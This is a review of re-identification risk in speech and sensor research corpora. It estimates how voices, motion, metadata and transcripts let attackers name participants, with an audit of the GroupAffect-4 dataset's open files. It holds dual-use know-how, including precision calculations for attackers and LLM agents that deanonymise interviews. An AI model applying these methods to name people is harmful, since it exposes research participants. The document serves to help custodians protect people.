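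Time can also weaken a match. In *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality*, Grandhi and Samet (2025) trained networks on the gaze of 407 people. Accuracy reached 97% on data from the same recording round but fell as low as 1.8% on some tasks 26 months later. Other gaze software may stay accurate for longer. Aziz and Komogortsev chose theirs because earlier tests had found it reliable for up to 37 months.

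Brain signals depend heavily on what the person is doing. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) reports an EER of 6.6% for one EEG dataset in which people imagined making movements, and 49.2%, close to guessing, for another in which they rested with their eyes open. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (2025) points out that most EEG studies use data from a single session. That makes matching easier because the sensors don't move. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) concludes that reliable identification over long periods is still difficult.

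Voices appear to stay identifiable for longer than other signals. *OpenSVBench* includes two test sets that pair recordings of the same speakers made long apart, and one network trained on VoxCeleb had an equal error rate of 3.6% on them. A related network trained on Chinese speech had a rate of 12.3%, so the result also depends on the software.

Of the other signals, movement has been tested on groups closest in size to those used for voice. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained software on five minutes of head and hand motion from each of 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a game in which people slice approaching blocks in time with music. In separate play sessions, the software identified the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of motion and 73% of the time from ten seconds. Wrist movement alone may be enough to identify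 people in everyday life. Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar (2026), in *Sharing digital health data responsibly*, cite the WristPrint study, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw data from a wrist motion sensor.

By these numbers, a heartbeat or eye movements can be as distinctive as a voice under good conditions, so distinctiveness alone does not explain why voices are more exposed.

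### Named recordings to compare with

To identify someone in a corpus, an attacker needs a distinctive signal and a named recording of the same kind of signal from the same person. If the attacker has named recordings for a share $p_R$ of the people in the corpus, and the software correctly matches a share $p_M$ of those people, the attacker can correctly name a share $p_R \times p_M$ of the people in the corpus.

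In a hypothetical example, if a heart signal has $p_M = 0.95$ but only one person in a thousand has a named heart recording within the attacker's reach, about one person in a thousand is exposed. If a voice has a $p_M$ of only 0.5 but one person in five has a named voice recording online, one person in ten is exposed. A custodian who looks only at matching accuracy would wrongly rank the heart signal as the greater risk.

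Brain imaging researchers already make this distinction. For *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to rate 34 types of brain data. They call data "distinctive" if it could set one person apart but poses no obvious re-identification risk, because linking it to anyone would take specialist knowledge or advanced technology. In their view, the risk depends largely on how well a pattern links to public records.

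Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the head shows how much the link matters. An ordinary scan includes the surface of the face. Pernet and colleagues cite a study of 182 people in which face recognition software matched faces reconstructed from scans to photographs. Free software was right up to 59% of the time and commercial software 92% to 98%. Every scan in that study had a matching photograph, which a real attacker could not count on. Custodians can remove the face from a scan before sharing it. Another study estimated that accuracy for such scans would be 9.6% with 157 candidates and 0.03% with 865,000. Removing the face leaves the brain as distinctive as before but deprives the attacker of the feature that photographs also show.

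A custodian cannot remove a separate identifying part from a voice, and recordings of named speakers are plentiful. The celebrity interviews in VoxCeleb2 came from YouTube, and parliaments publish their members' speeches. Coverage of ordinary people is surely patchier. Someone who has given a webinar or appeared on a podcast has left a public recording to match against, but others may not have. Recorded video calls cover more people, but anyone matching voices would need access to the files.

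For other signals, the likely references sit in fewer hands:

| Signal | Possible source of a named recording | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Interviews, podcasts, webinars, recorded calls | Anyone, if the recording is public |
| Face | Photographs, video | Anyone, if the images are public |
| VR head and hand motion | Game replays linked to player accounts | Other players, the game company |
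| Wrist motion, pulse | Smartwatch accounts | The device company and its partners |
| Gaze | Headset accounts, laboratory studies | Headset companies, researchers |
| ECG, EEG, brain scans | Medical and research records | Staff with access to the records |

Public collections of the medical signals usually omit names. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) notes that the ECG identification studies it covers used public databases with no protected health information. Matching two such records would not by itself reveal anyone's name.

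VR motion is the main exception. Beat Saber players who installed the BeatLeader extension uploaded their replays to a leaderboard that other users could view, and Nair and colleagues obtained more than 2.6 million of these replays. *SoK* (Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 papers on headset motion, reports that researchers have since assembled motion data from as many as 105,000 users. But player names are often nicknames, and a person swinging at blocks moves very differently from one sitting in a meeting. A custodian whose participants played Beat Saber would have more reason to worry.

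It is harder to decide whether wrist-motion data should be released openly. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* puts its wrist data under controlled access, citing the proven re-identification risk of such data and the terms of its consent forms. GroupAffect-4 releases its wrist data openly. Its participants sat at a table for about 70 minutes, which gives an attacker much less varied movement than WristPrint's full day, and few outsiders hold wrist data linked to names. The open release is therefore defensible for now, but nobody can recall files that others have copied, and collections of named wrist data may grow, as they did for VR motion.

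### Recognition by ear

People who know a speaker can recognise the voice from memory, so a limit on speaker recognition software would not stop a coworker from identifying a recording. People can also recognise acquaintances by their movement, though less reliably. Nair and colleagues recount a 1977 experiment with six participants in which people identified their friends 38% of the time from the motion of eight points attached to the body. Colleagues never learn what one another's pulse or skin conductance traces look like, so an acquaintance would have to identify someone from those files by other means, such as the date of a session or an unusual questionnaire answer.

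### Where a voice can still get through

Far-field audio is a weaker match for most reference recordings, but it can still identify a speaker. Qin and colleagues' best combination of systems had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.3% on phrases of about a second, recorded from one to five metres away, when the reference was also a far-field recording. Telephone speech, which speaker recognition researchers used for years, can identify people too. A custodian who restricts access to a corpus's lapel microphone recordings should therefore restrict the room microphone recordings as well, unless a test on the corpus's own recordings supports a different choice.

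Motion sensors may pick up speech when they sit on the head. *Beyond the Headset* (2026), a review of headset privacy in healthcare, lists a study called Face-Mic that used headset motion sensors to infer speech and speaker identity from small facial movements. A slow wrist sensor is less likely to capture speech. The one in GroupAffect-4 takes about 25 readings per second, so it can directly represent vibrations only up to 12.5 per second, while an adult's vocal folds usually vibrate more than 80 times per second. Data from faster sensors on glasses, headsets or earphones is worth checking for speech before a custodian classifies it as movement data and releases it.

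The ranking of signals also relies on comparing studies with different people, devices and group sizes. Chikwetu and colleagues included only studies that tested one sensor at a time. Of the 62 papers on attacks that Ibragimov and colleagues examined, 30 combined at least two kinds of motion, but none covered the eyes, head, hands, face and whole body together. A corpus with voice, gaze and pulse from the same people could support a fairer test if the participants returned for a second session some weeks later. Researchers could then match each channel across the two sessions, using the same list of candidates for every channel. Matching one GroupAffect-4 task to another would be easier, but it would make every signal look more identifying than it is, because the participants kept the same sensors on throughout.

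## Estimating how many speakers could be identified

Speaker recognition software produces false matches as well as correct ones, and an estimate of risk has to count both. Wiepert and colleagues did this in searches of up to six million comparisons to find out whether a hospital could share unaltered speech as de-identified data under US health privacy law. The law allows this if an expert judges the risk to be low.

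### How false matches accumulate

Wiepert and colleagues use "search space" to mean the number of comparisons an attacker must make, which equals the number of known speakers times the number of released speakers.

No collection pairs clinical recordings with public recordings of the same patients, so the researchers simulated the attack with VoxCeleb's 7,363 celebrities. For each run, they drew a known set of 1,000 to 7,205 speakers and an unknown set of 150 to 1,000, with five people appearing in both. The software had many recordings of each known speaker but only one of each unknown speaker, as if the corpus had released its clips without showing which ones came from the same person. The software used their strict threshold, which penalises false matches heavily. They made 50 random draws at each size.

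In the smallest search, the software found about two of the five shared speakers and produced 0.04 false matches per run. In the largest, it still found about two, but produced 2.84 false matches per run. The additional false matches made the correct names harder to pick out, but the software still returned those names, so the speakers were no better hidden.

The team also tried two cases that favour the attacker. In one, the attacker knows that five people are in both sets and keeps only the five best matches. In the other, every released speaker is also in the known set. The table gives the number of false matches for each correct one:

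| Search space | Five shared speakers | Five shared, best five matches kept | All speakers shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 comparisons | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 6 million comparisons | 1.41 | 1.24 | 0.008 |

Knowing the number of shared speakers hardly helped to identify them, because some false matches scored higher than true ones. Identification improved greatly when every released speaker was in the known set. With only five shared speakers, every false match had involved a released speaker outside the known set, and now there were no such speakers.

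With five shared speakers, the false acceptance rate averaged 4.15 in 10 million, or one false match in about 2.4 million comparisons. The rate stayed fairly level as the search grew, which makes it useful for estimating other searches. But the standard deviation across runs was 7.26 in 10 million, larger than the average, so the rate for a single release could be quite different from the average.

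### The custodian's calculation

If $f$ is the false acceptance rate, $K$ the number of known speakers and $R$ the number of released speakers, a custodian can expect about

$$F = f \times K \times R$$

false matches. If $m$ people are in both sets and the software finds a share $h$ of them (the hit rate), it also returns $h \times m$ correct matches. Precision, the share of accepted matches that are correct, is then roughly

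$$\text{precision} = \frac{hm}{hm + fKR}$$

Take a corpus of 40 speakers, the size of GroupAffect-4. One attacker has recordings of 500 colleagues, perhaps from company meetings, and makes 20,000 comparisons. Another has collected the voices of a million strangers from the internet and makes 40 million. At the average rate from the VoxCeleb runs, the first can expect 0.008 false matches and the second about 17. The table assumes a hit rate of 40%, as in those runs, and tries two values for the overlap:

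| Known set | Speakers in both sets | Correct matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 colleagues | 20 | 8 | 0.008 | 99.9% |
| 500 colleagues | 2 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 99% |
| 1 million strangers | 20 | 8 | 17 | 33% |
| 1 million strangers | 2 | 0.8 | 17 | 5% |

The smaller set of known voices poses the greater risk. Even if both sets include the same two participants, the attacker with 500 voices can trust nearly every match, while the attacker with a million gets about twenty wrong names for each right one. A set of the participants' colleagues is also likely to include more of the participants than a set of a million strangers, which might include none.

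An attacker with a large known set can still do harm. Seventeen or eighteen candidate names are few enough to check by hand against a job, a city or a photograph. Wiepert and colleagues did not model such checks. False matches can also harm people, because someone who was never in a clinical study could be mistaken for a patient.

Wiepert and colleagues suggest releasing larger datasets as one way to reduce the risk. The formula gives little support for this if a fixed share $s$ of participants has a recording within the attacker's reach. The overlap is then $m = sR$, and the number of released speakers cancels out:

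$$\text{precision} = \frac{hs}{hs + fK}$$

Doubling the corpus would double both the number of people correctly named and the number of false matches, leaving precision unchanged. In the experiments, a larger unknown set lowered precision because the team kept the overlap at five people. The team argues that reliability could still fall if the overlap grew with the corpus, since the share of false matches also rose when every speaker was in both sets. However, the largest search with full overlap produced only one false match for every 125 correct ones.

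### Speech tasks

The VoxCeleb runs compared interviews with interviews. To test clinical speech, Wiepert and colleagues used the Mayo Clinic's recordings of 941 speakers, who had repeated sentences, words and syllables, read a passage aloud or held a vowel ("aaaah"). The known set usually had 500 speakers and the unknown set 55, again with five people in both. They used the looser default threshold for these tests.

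When both sets contained repeated sentences, the software made 0.54 false matches for each correct one. They then kept sentences in the known set and changed the task in the unknown set, and afterwards used the same task in both. For reading aloud they report only the first figure, 1.09. The ratios for the other tasks were:

| Released speech | Attacker has sentences | Attacker has the same task |
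|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| "Puh-tuh-kuh" | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| One syllable repeated quickly | 8 | 1.17 |
| Held vowel | 98.5 | 0.39 |

A held vowel was almost impossible to match to a sentence but easy to match to another held vowel. Wiepert and colleagues suggest the traits the software learned from sentences don't carry over to a single sustained sound. Two held vowels differ mainly in the voice, because the speaker has no words to stress and no rhythm to vary. The researchers recommend sharing vowels as a lower-risk option only while there is no public collection of vowel recordings to match them against.

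The advice to assume that more speech makes matching easier did not always hold in these tests. When the team averaged the embeddings of everything an unknown speaker had recorded, including the syllables and vowels, false matches rose to 2.56 for each correct one. Averaging works better when the clips are similar. The type of speech gives GroupAffect-4 participants little protection, because most of each channel is ordinary conversation.

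If the software found all five shared speakers in the sentence test, it made about 2.7 false matches in 27,500 comparisons, or one in 10,000. That is more than 200 times the VoxCeleb rate. The looser threshold must explain some of the difference. Wiepert and colleagues also point to the speech disorders, the short recordings and everyone in the unknown set saying the same sentence.

At a false-match rate of one in 10,000, the attacker with 500 colleagues would get two false matches instead of 0.008. A threshold that loose would also find most of the shared speakers, and if it found all 20, precision would still be about 91%. For the attacker with a million strangers, the same rate would produce 4,000 false matches and make the search useless. The ranking of the two attackers is therefore much more certain than any single number in the estimate.

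### CANDOR's test on single speakers

An independent group has since applied Wiepert and colleagues' published method to other recordings. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 61 speech corpora in 17 languages, assembled for research on dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by neurological injury or disease. Four of the corpora contain only one speaker each. The group ran the method on three of these and has not yet assessed the fourth.

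Against about 2,300 other speakers, precision for two of the people was between 0.017 (about 58 wrong matches for each right one) and 0.14. For the third, it was 0.82 (about one wrong match for every four or five right ones). Precision was close to 1 when the known set contained only the person in question.

Muller and colleagues conclude that the risk depends mainly on the size of the search space. Their figures fit this, but the result for a known set of one is close to guaranteed, since there is nobody else to match by mistake. That test represents an attacker who already suspects who the speaker is and wants confirmation. The larger test is more informative, but its result doesn't agree well with the VoxCeleb rate. At that rate, comparing one recording with 2,300 people would give about 0.001 false matches. Unless the software almost never found the right speaker, it must have made false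 matches far more often on these recordings.

By contrast, an average rate would have understated how reliably the third person could be identified. Muller and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was the voice or the recording equipment. They doubt that dysarthria was responsible, citing a study of more than 3,800 people with speech disorders in which dysarthric voices were about as easy to recognise as healthy ones.

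The collection also shows how held vowels can stop protecting a speaker's identity. One of its corpora consists of held vowels and repeated syllables, and other researchers can obtain it under a research-only agreement. They could then compare it with a newly released set of vowels, though coded recordings would not give them names.

### Measuring the rates on one's own recordings

With results this variable, a custodian would do better to measure the false acceptance rate than to use one measured elsewhere. The corpus alone is too small for this, because its 40 speakers form only 780 pairs of different people. If none of those pairs produces a false match, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of comparisons) puts the rate below about one in 260 with 95% confidence. A rate at that limit would still produce about 77 false matches in the search of 500 colleagues.

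Comparing the 40 speakers with 7,000 outside voices gives 280,000 comparisons. If none matched, the upper limit on the false-match rate would be about one in 93,000, or 0.2 false matches among the colleagues. The true limit is somewhat higher because the comparisons share speakers and so aren't independent. The outside speakers should be people who did not take part and whose voices the software hasn't been trained on. Their recordings should resemble the ones an attacker would have.

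Measuring the hit rate requires a second recording of the participants from another setting, such as a video call some weeks later. A handful of volunteers would be enough to show whether the rate is nearer 40% or 90%.

### Whether the practical risk is small

Wiepert and colleagues conclude that the risk appears small in practice if the search space is large enough. They reason that an attacker who knows nothing about the patients has to collect voices indiscriminately, and that many people post no recordings under their own names. The conclusion is reasonable for such an attacker, but several features of the experiment limit how far it generalizes.

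The first is that the software's network had already been trained on recordings of most of the speakers. The recordings came from VoxCeleb, and by the counts in *VoxWatch* (2023), a benchmark for identifying speakers, 7,205 of its 7,363 people are in the portions that developers normally use for training. Wiepert and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that it exaggerates the risk, because a network distinguishes voices it was trained on better than new ones. They also ran a smaller test with only the held-out speakers as the unknown set. They think this test understates the risk, and they place the true risk between the two results.

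A test on unfamiliar voices suggests that the exaggeration isn't large. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *VoxBlink2*, trained a network on 111,284 YouTube users and tested it on users from an earlier collection that they had deliberately kept separate. The software had to name each speaker who was in the known set and reject everyone else. With five reference clips per known speaker, the results were:

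| Known speakers | Found, with 1% of outsiders wrongly named | Found, with 0.1% of outsiders wrongly named | Closest voice correct, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| 600 | 95% | 92% | 98% |
| 6,000 | 87% | 25% | 97% |

At the VoxCeleb false acceptance rate, a search of 6,000 people would wrongly name about 0.25% of outsiders. That figure falls between those for the two thresholds in the table, and the 40% hit rate falls between their hit rates of 25% and 87%. The two experiments roughly agree, although Lin and colleagues drew their clips from people's own YouTube accounts, where the microphone and room may often have been the same.

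Newer software also makes fewer mistakes than the 2020 network in Wiepert and colleagues' study. Borodin and colleagues used a network that had not trained on VoxCeleb1 to search that dataset for the recording closest to a given clip. The closest recording belonged to the same speaker more than 99.9% of the time, though some of those pairs may come from the same interview, which would make them easier to match.

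Another limit is that each unknown speaker is represented by only one clip. In a corpus like GroupAffect-4, an attacker could average several minutes of similar speech from a close-talk channel, so 40% is probably too low an estimate of the hit rate.

The conclusion also doesn't cover an attacker looking for a particular person. With only 40 comparisons to make, that attacker has practically no chance of a false match at the VoxCeleb rate. An attacker who knows that the person took part can pick the closest voice, which was right 98% of the time in Lin and colleagues' test with 60 known speakers and a single reference clip. Wiepert and colleagues themselves warn that people who tell others about their participation reduce the known set to one. Other information that narrows the candidates, such as a released age or date, has a similar effect.

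How many speakers could be identified is a separate question from whether anyone will try. Wiepert and colleagues point out that most recipients of research data have no reason to identify anyone, and that agreements and monitored access discourage the rest. They are more concerned about public releases. Companies have collected billions of photographs from websites and built search engines that find a face from a picture. A similar engine for voices would include any speech corpus that anyone could download. Someone searching for a voice for an unrelated reason could then be shown a medical recording. Requiring an application for access would at least keep the audio out of this kind of automatic collection.

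The reassuring result at six million comparisons is the wrong one to rely on for a corpus whose participants come from one employer, clinic or town. The custodian should first estimate the risk from people who know that community, then the risk from strangers with large collections.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Precision depends on the attacker's threshold, and it says nothing about a recording that narrows the candidates without producing a name. Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, proposed a measure that covers both cases. The software compares a recording with $N$ reference voices, one of which belongs to the right speaker, and sorts them from most to least similar. The evaluator notes the right speaker's position, or rank, and repeats this for many recordings. If the right speaker lands at rank $k$ in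 a share $p_k$ of the tests, the similarity rank disclosure at that rank is

$$\varepsilon_k = \log_2(N\,p_k)$$

Without the recording, each voice would have had a probability of $1/N$. One bit of disclosure means that the recording doubled that probability for the voice at rank $k$, and two bits mean that it quadrupled it. A negative value means that the voice became less likely. The mean disclosure, $\sum_k p_k\,\varepsilon_k$, describes the typical recording. The maximum describes the most revealing rank, which is normally the first. (The published formulas contain sign errors, but this version reproduces the published results.)

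Picking one person out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits of information. This is about 20 bits for a million strangers, 9 for 500 colleagues and 5.3 for the 40 speakers in a small corpus, so a leak that barely narrows a search of the internet can come close to identifying someone in a small group.

Bäckström and colleagues measured speaker embeddings on VoxCeleb and three other features on Fisher, a collection of ten-minute telephone calls: pitch, speech sounds and language style. For the first two, they measured how often each pitch and each of 256 software-learned sound categories occurred in 30 seconds of speech. They measured language style from two minutes of transcript, including filler words and hesitations but no measures of topic.

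| Feature | Speakers | Right speaker ranked first | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker embedding | 1,251 | 96.7% | 9.97 of 10.3 bits |
| Speech sounds | 11,696 | 10.8% | 2.45 of 13.5 bits |
| Pitch | 11,696 | 0.4% | 0.99 of 13.5 bits |
| Language style | 11,696 | 0.6% | 0.66 of 13.5 bits |

The embedding alone nearly identifies the speaker, though this network too had probably trained on most of the voices. The other features leak much less, but an attacker can combine them. If they were independent, the lower three rows would add up to 4.1 bits, enough to reduce 11,696 equally likely candidates to the equivalent of about 680. Pitch and speech sounds come from the same voice and may overlap, so the real total could be lower. The test also compared pieces of the same call, where the telephone line and the speaker's mood stay the same. Matching recordings from different days would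 be harder.

Some speakers are much more exposed than the average. Bäckström and colleagues estimated the disclosure for each speaker and found a few who were almost fully identifiable from any one of the four features, including pitch. Removing these speakers from a corpus before release may not be enough, because different software can expose different speakers. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* tested 4,949 disguised voices under 18 combinations of disguise, attacking software and amount of speech. Only five speakers were easy to link in all 18 combinations, while 87% were easy to link in at least one.

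*Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues, June 2026) applied the measure to 40 people reading audiobooks. Unaltered speech disclosed 2.19 bits on average and 4.50 at most, out of a possible 5.3, and the right speaker ranked first 56.6% of the time. That is much lower than the 96.7% among 1,251 people, even though the group was far smaller. The software probably explains much of the difference. Both teams used the same network design, but the equal error rate on unaltered speech was 4.6% in the 2026 evaluation and 0.76% in the 2025 one.

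Chandra and colleagues also tested seven systems that disguise voices, using attackers trained on the disguised speech. Two of the systems protected speakers very differently despite having almost the same equal error rate, 40.9% and 40.8%. Mean disclosure was 0.03 bits for the first and 3.12 bits for the second. The right speaker came first 4.6% of the time with the first system, close to the 2.5% expected from guessing, and 69.4% of the time with the second. They suspect that the second system had left the reference recordings effectively undisguised. If so, the standard test compared disguised voices with ordinary ones, and that mismatch, rather than real privacy, would explain the high error rate.

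## How metadata, transcripts and background sound add to the risk

Side information is anything an attacker knows about a speaker besides the sound of the voice, such as the speaker's age or employer, the session date or what the speaker said. It can shrink the list of people whose voices the attacker needs to compare. If it is specific enough, it can identify the speaker without any voice comparison.

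### How attributes shrink the pool

Suppose an attacker has named recordings of a million adults, and a corpus comes with a table of each speaker's sex, age band, region and employer. If these attributes are independent, each one cuts the pool to the share of people who have the same value. The shares below are made up for illustration:

| Attribute | Share of people who fit | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
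| None | | 1,000,000 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| Ten-year age band | 1 in 6 | 83,000 |
| Region | 1 in 10 | 8,300 |
| Employer | 1 in 400 | 21 |

Together the four attributes supply about 15.5 of the 20 bits needed to pick one person out of a million. More than half of that comes from the employer, because so few people share it. Real attributes overlap, so the true total is usually smaller. If a company has only one office, for example, the region adds little once the attacker knows the employer.

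A smaller pool also makes voice matches more reliable, as it did for the attacker with 500 colleagues. But the remaining people resemble each other more, which offsets some of this gain, as the higher error rates on the hard VoxCeleb1 list suggest.

### Singling out with a location

Public speech corpora contain little information about their speakers, and collecting more would expose the people researchers want to protect. Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy*, therefore assigned synthetic locations to real voices. They distributed 22,024 English speakers from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, across the census areas of Rutland, a district in England. Each area received its correct share of people and roughly the right mix of ages and genders. They also grouped the speakers into synthetic households and altered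 their voices with a standard anonymisation system.

The attacker in this study tries to single out a speaker with a rule, such as "sounds at least this similar to a given recording and lives in this area", and succeeds if exactly one person in the dataset fits it.

A rule can succeed by luck. In a group of 365 people, "born on 14 March" fits exactly one person about 37% of the time, even if whoever chose the date knew nothing about the group. To see why, let $w$ be the probability that a random person fits the rule and $n$ the number of people. The probability that one particular person fits and the other $n-1$ do not is $w(1-w)^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ people could be the one who fits, so the probability of singling somebody out is

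$$P = n\,w\,(1-w)^{n-1}$$

This is highest at $w = 1/n$, when the attacker expects the rule to fit one person. Substituting that value gives the chance reference:

$$P_{\text{ref}} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}$$

As the group size $n$ grows, the reference approaches $1/e$, or about 0.37. It is higher for small groups, at 0.39 for ten people, 0.41 for five and 0.5 for two. For one person it is 1, because the location alone singles that person out. Side information creates small groups, so an evaluator has to recalculate the reference for each one. Thiombiano and colleagues used a dataset of only 30 people, in which the smallest census areas held 1.3 candidates on average and the reference was 0.88. A fixed reference of 0.37 would have overstated the voice's contribution by up to six times at that level, and by about thirty times for people who lived alone.

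The main results come from 12,800 speakers with one test utterance each and an attacker who had trained the software on altered voices:

| Known besides the voice | Average candidates left | Chance reference | Singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12,800 | 0.368 | 0.380 |
| Large census area | 2,583 | 0.368 | 0.419 |
| Medium census area | 540 | 0.368 | 0.493 |
| Small census area | 123 | 0.370 | 0.585 |
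| Small area, lives alone | 24 | 0.378 | 0.718 |

Without a location, the altered voices looked almost perfectly safe. With the most precise location and household size, the attacker singled out speakers 72% of the time, nearly twice the chance rate. The voices still carried identifying information, but not enough on their own to isolate one person among thousands. An attacker whose software had been trained only on ordinary speech gained much less, from 0.343 to 0.395.

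Side information about only some of the speakers also helps the attacker. Knowing the location of 10% of them raised the overall rate, mostly because the attacker singled out more of that 10%.

Location mattered less when the attacker had more speech. In a test with 3,200 speakers and no location data, the attacker's success rate rose from 0.42 with one utterance to 0.95 with 30. A close-talk channel with several minutes of speech therefore carries a high risk of re-identification with or without a participant table. A table adds most to the risk of short or altered clips, which a custodian might otherwise consider safe to share.

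The locations are synthetic, so these figures show how side information can work but don't measure any real group's exposure. The team assigned locations without regard to how the voices sounded. Real neighbours often share an accent, which could make them harder to tell apart, though an accent could also help confirm where someone lives. Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues warn in a companion paper, *Studying Voice Privacy Risks with Side Information through Partially Synthetic Data*, that unrealistic attributes can bias this kind of estimate.

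### Attributes inferred from the voice

Deleting a column from the participant table doesn't remove that information from the audio. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* describes a test in which software guessed the gender, age group, accent and profession of 72 celebrities from VoxCeleb2 from the sound of their speech. With all of a person's clips, it was right 99% of the time for gender, 83% for age group, 75% for accent and 60% for profession.

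The researchers then combined the four guesses from a single clip into a profile and looked for an identical profile among the 72 named speakers. If several people matched, they picked one at random. When the named speakers' profiles also came from software, the attack found the right person 33% of the time, compared with 1.4% for random guessing. When those profiles held the true values, it succeeded 28% of the time.

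The guessed profiles worked better because the software tended to repeat its mistakes. If it labels a Dutch speaker as German every time, the wrong label still links that person's clips. Rahman, Thiombiano and Larson argue in *Why Voice Privacy Researchers Should Worry About Attribute Inference?* that privacy tests should therefore check whether guesses are consistent as well as correct.

An attacker who has named recordings would do better to compare speaker embeddings directly. Profiles are more useful to an attacker with no recordings, because a staff directory or a set of online biographies could replace the known voices. The 28% result is the closest to that situation, but it probably overstates the risk for a workplace corpus, because celebrities with 29 possible accents and six kinds of profession differ more than colleagues in one office.

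### What people say

Software can remove most names, employers and places from a transcript. Combinations of ordinary details that together fit only one person, such as a job, a project and a year, are harder to remove. Language models with web search have made it much easier to identify people from these combinations.

The best evidence that transcripts add to the risk comes from 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected the 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned a publication and had a language model search for it. The model found the publication in six cases. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the six publications were theses, which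 have only one author, whereas a paper with several authors leaves several candidates. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search on 33 of the scientists. Their software returned 11 names, nine of which they judged correct. Neither Li nor Lermen and colleagues had a list of the true names, so both judged matches by comparing the interviews with public information.

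For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) had a language model write 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, so the correct identities were known. The five best of 15 model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Custodians can't rely on AI companies to block re-identification attempts, because two of the five used models that anyone can download.

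On the 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up across repeated searches. Nobody has confirmed these matches, and the searches may have missed others. The synthetic rate is much higher at least partly because Wen and Li chose people with a public profile. Results also varied by occupation, with the models confidently and correctly naming an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A corpus of academics or company founders is therefore a greater concern for a custodian than one of people with little about themselves online.

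Masking names and places offered little protection when Wen and Li tested it on 143 synthetic interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. The models' average success rate fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Removing the specific phrases that had revealed people's identities worked better. A small model trained to find such phrases cut the average success rate to 35% by changing less than 3% of the text. Nearly half of the personal facts in the interviews appeared in the first answer, where people described their work, so a custodian with little time for manual checking would do best to start there.

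*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that identifies the main topic of an interview, then keeps details about that topic and makes the rest more general. In an interview about back pain, for instance, an editor could keep the symptoms but change a named hospital to "a hospital" and an unusual job to "manual work".

Word choice can also link recordings of the same speaker, even when the topic reveals nothing. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith, 2023) found that software for identifying writers worked surprisingly well on some conversations, but much less well when speakers discussed the same topic. *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio* (Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues, 2025) then tested telephone calls in which the same person always discussed different topics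 and different people discussed the same one. Even after synthetic voices replaced the originals, the wording still helped link calls by the same speaker, and accuracy improved with more utterances. Paraphrasing the transcripts reduced accuracy to about chance.

Bäckström and colleagues measured 0.66 bits from two minutes of transcript, which suggests that style is a weak clue for most people. It is probably more useful for confirming a suspected speaker than for searching a large population.

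Time stamps can add to what the words reveal. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) reports a test that identified audiobook readers from the sequence of speech sounds alone. The equal error rate was 30.4%, and it fell to 23.7% when the software also had the length of each sound. Much of this accuracy came from the distinctive books the speakers were reading, but the difference suggests that timing also carries some information. Word timings are coarser than sound timings and should reveal less.

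### Background sound and recording times

A station announcement, a church bell or someone calling a colleague's name in the corridor can reveal where a recording took place. Thiombiano and colleagues mentioned background sound as a rough clue to location but did not test this. A custodian can at least listen to the start and end of each session, when people may still be entering or leaving. Room microphones need particular care because they pick up more of these sounds than lapel microphones.

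The date and time of a recording can identify a participant without any audio. A colleague may remember who was away from their desk at that time, and an employer may have calendars and door records that show the same. Deleting the date from the participant table isn't enough if it also appears in file names or in the time stamps of the sensor data.

### Auditing GroupAffect-4's open files

GroupAffect-4 restricts access to its audio, but its open files contain several kinds of side information. Because Seikavandi and colleagues recruited partly through staff networks, an attacker could start with a list of employees instead of the general population.

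Anyone can download the participants' age, sex, handedness, education and English proficiency. Ages run from 23 to 58, with an average of 35 and a standard deviation of nine years. If the files give exact ages and these roughly follow a bell curve, more than half of the participants probably share their combination of sex and age with no one else in the corpus. In a company of 500 people with a similar mix of ages, knowing a typical participant's sex and exact age would narrow the search to about eight people. Education and language proficiency could narrow it further.

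The paper also gives the date of each session. The ten sessions took place on six days in March 2026, and three of those days had only one session. A colleague who knows which day someone took part can narrow the 40 participants to between four and 12, and sex and age would often be enough to identify the person within that group.

The transcripts may be even more revealing. One part of the paper places them in a package for reviewers, but Seikavandi and colleagues' release record lists them as open. The paper reports turn-taking figures from the transcripts for the opening chat, so the transcripts probably include participants' introductions. The datasheet mentions anonymisation as a processing step but gives no details. A custodian would want to check the introductions first for names, job titles and departments, because the later tasks gave people less reason to talk about themselves.

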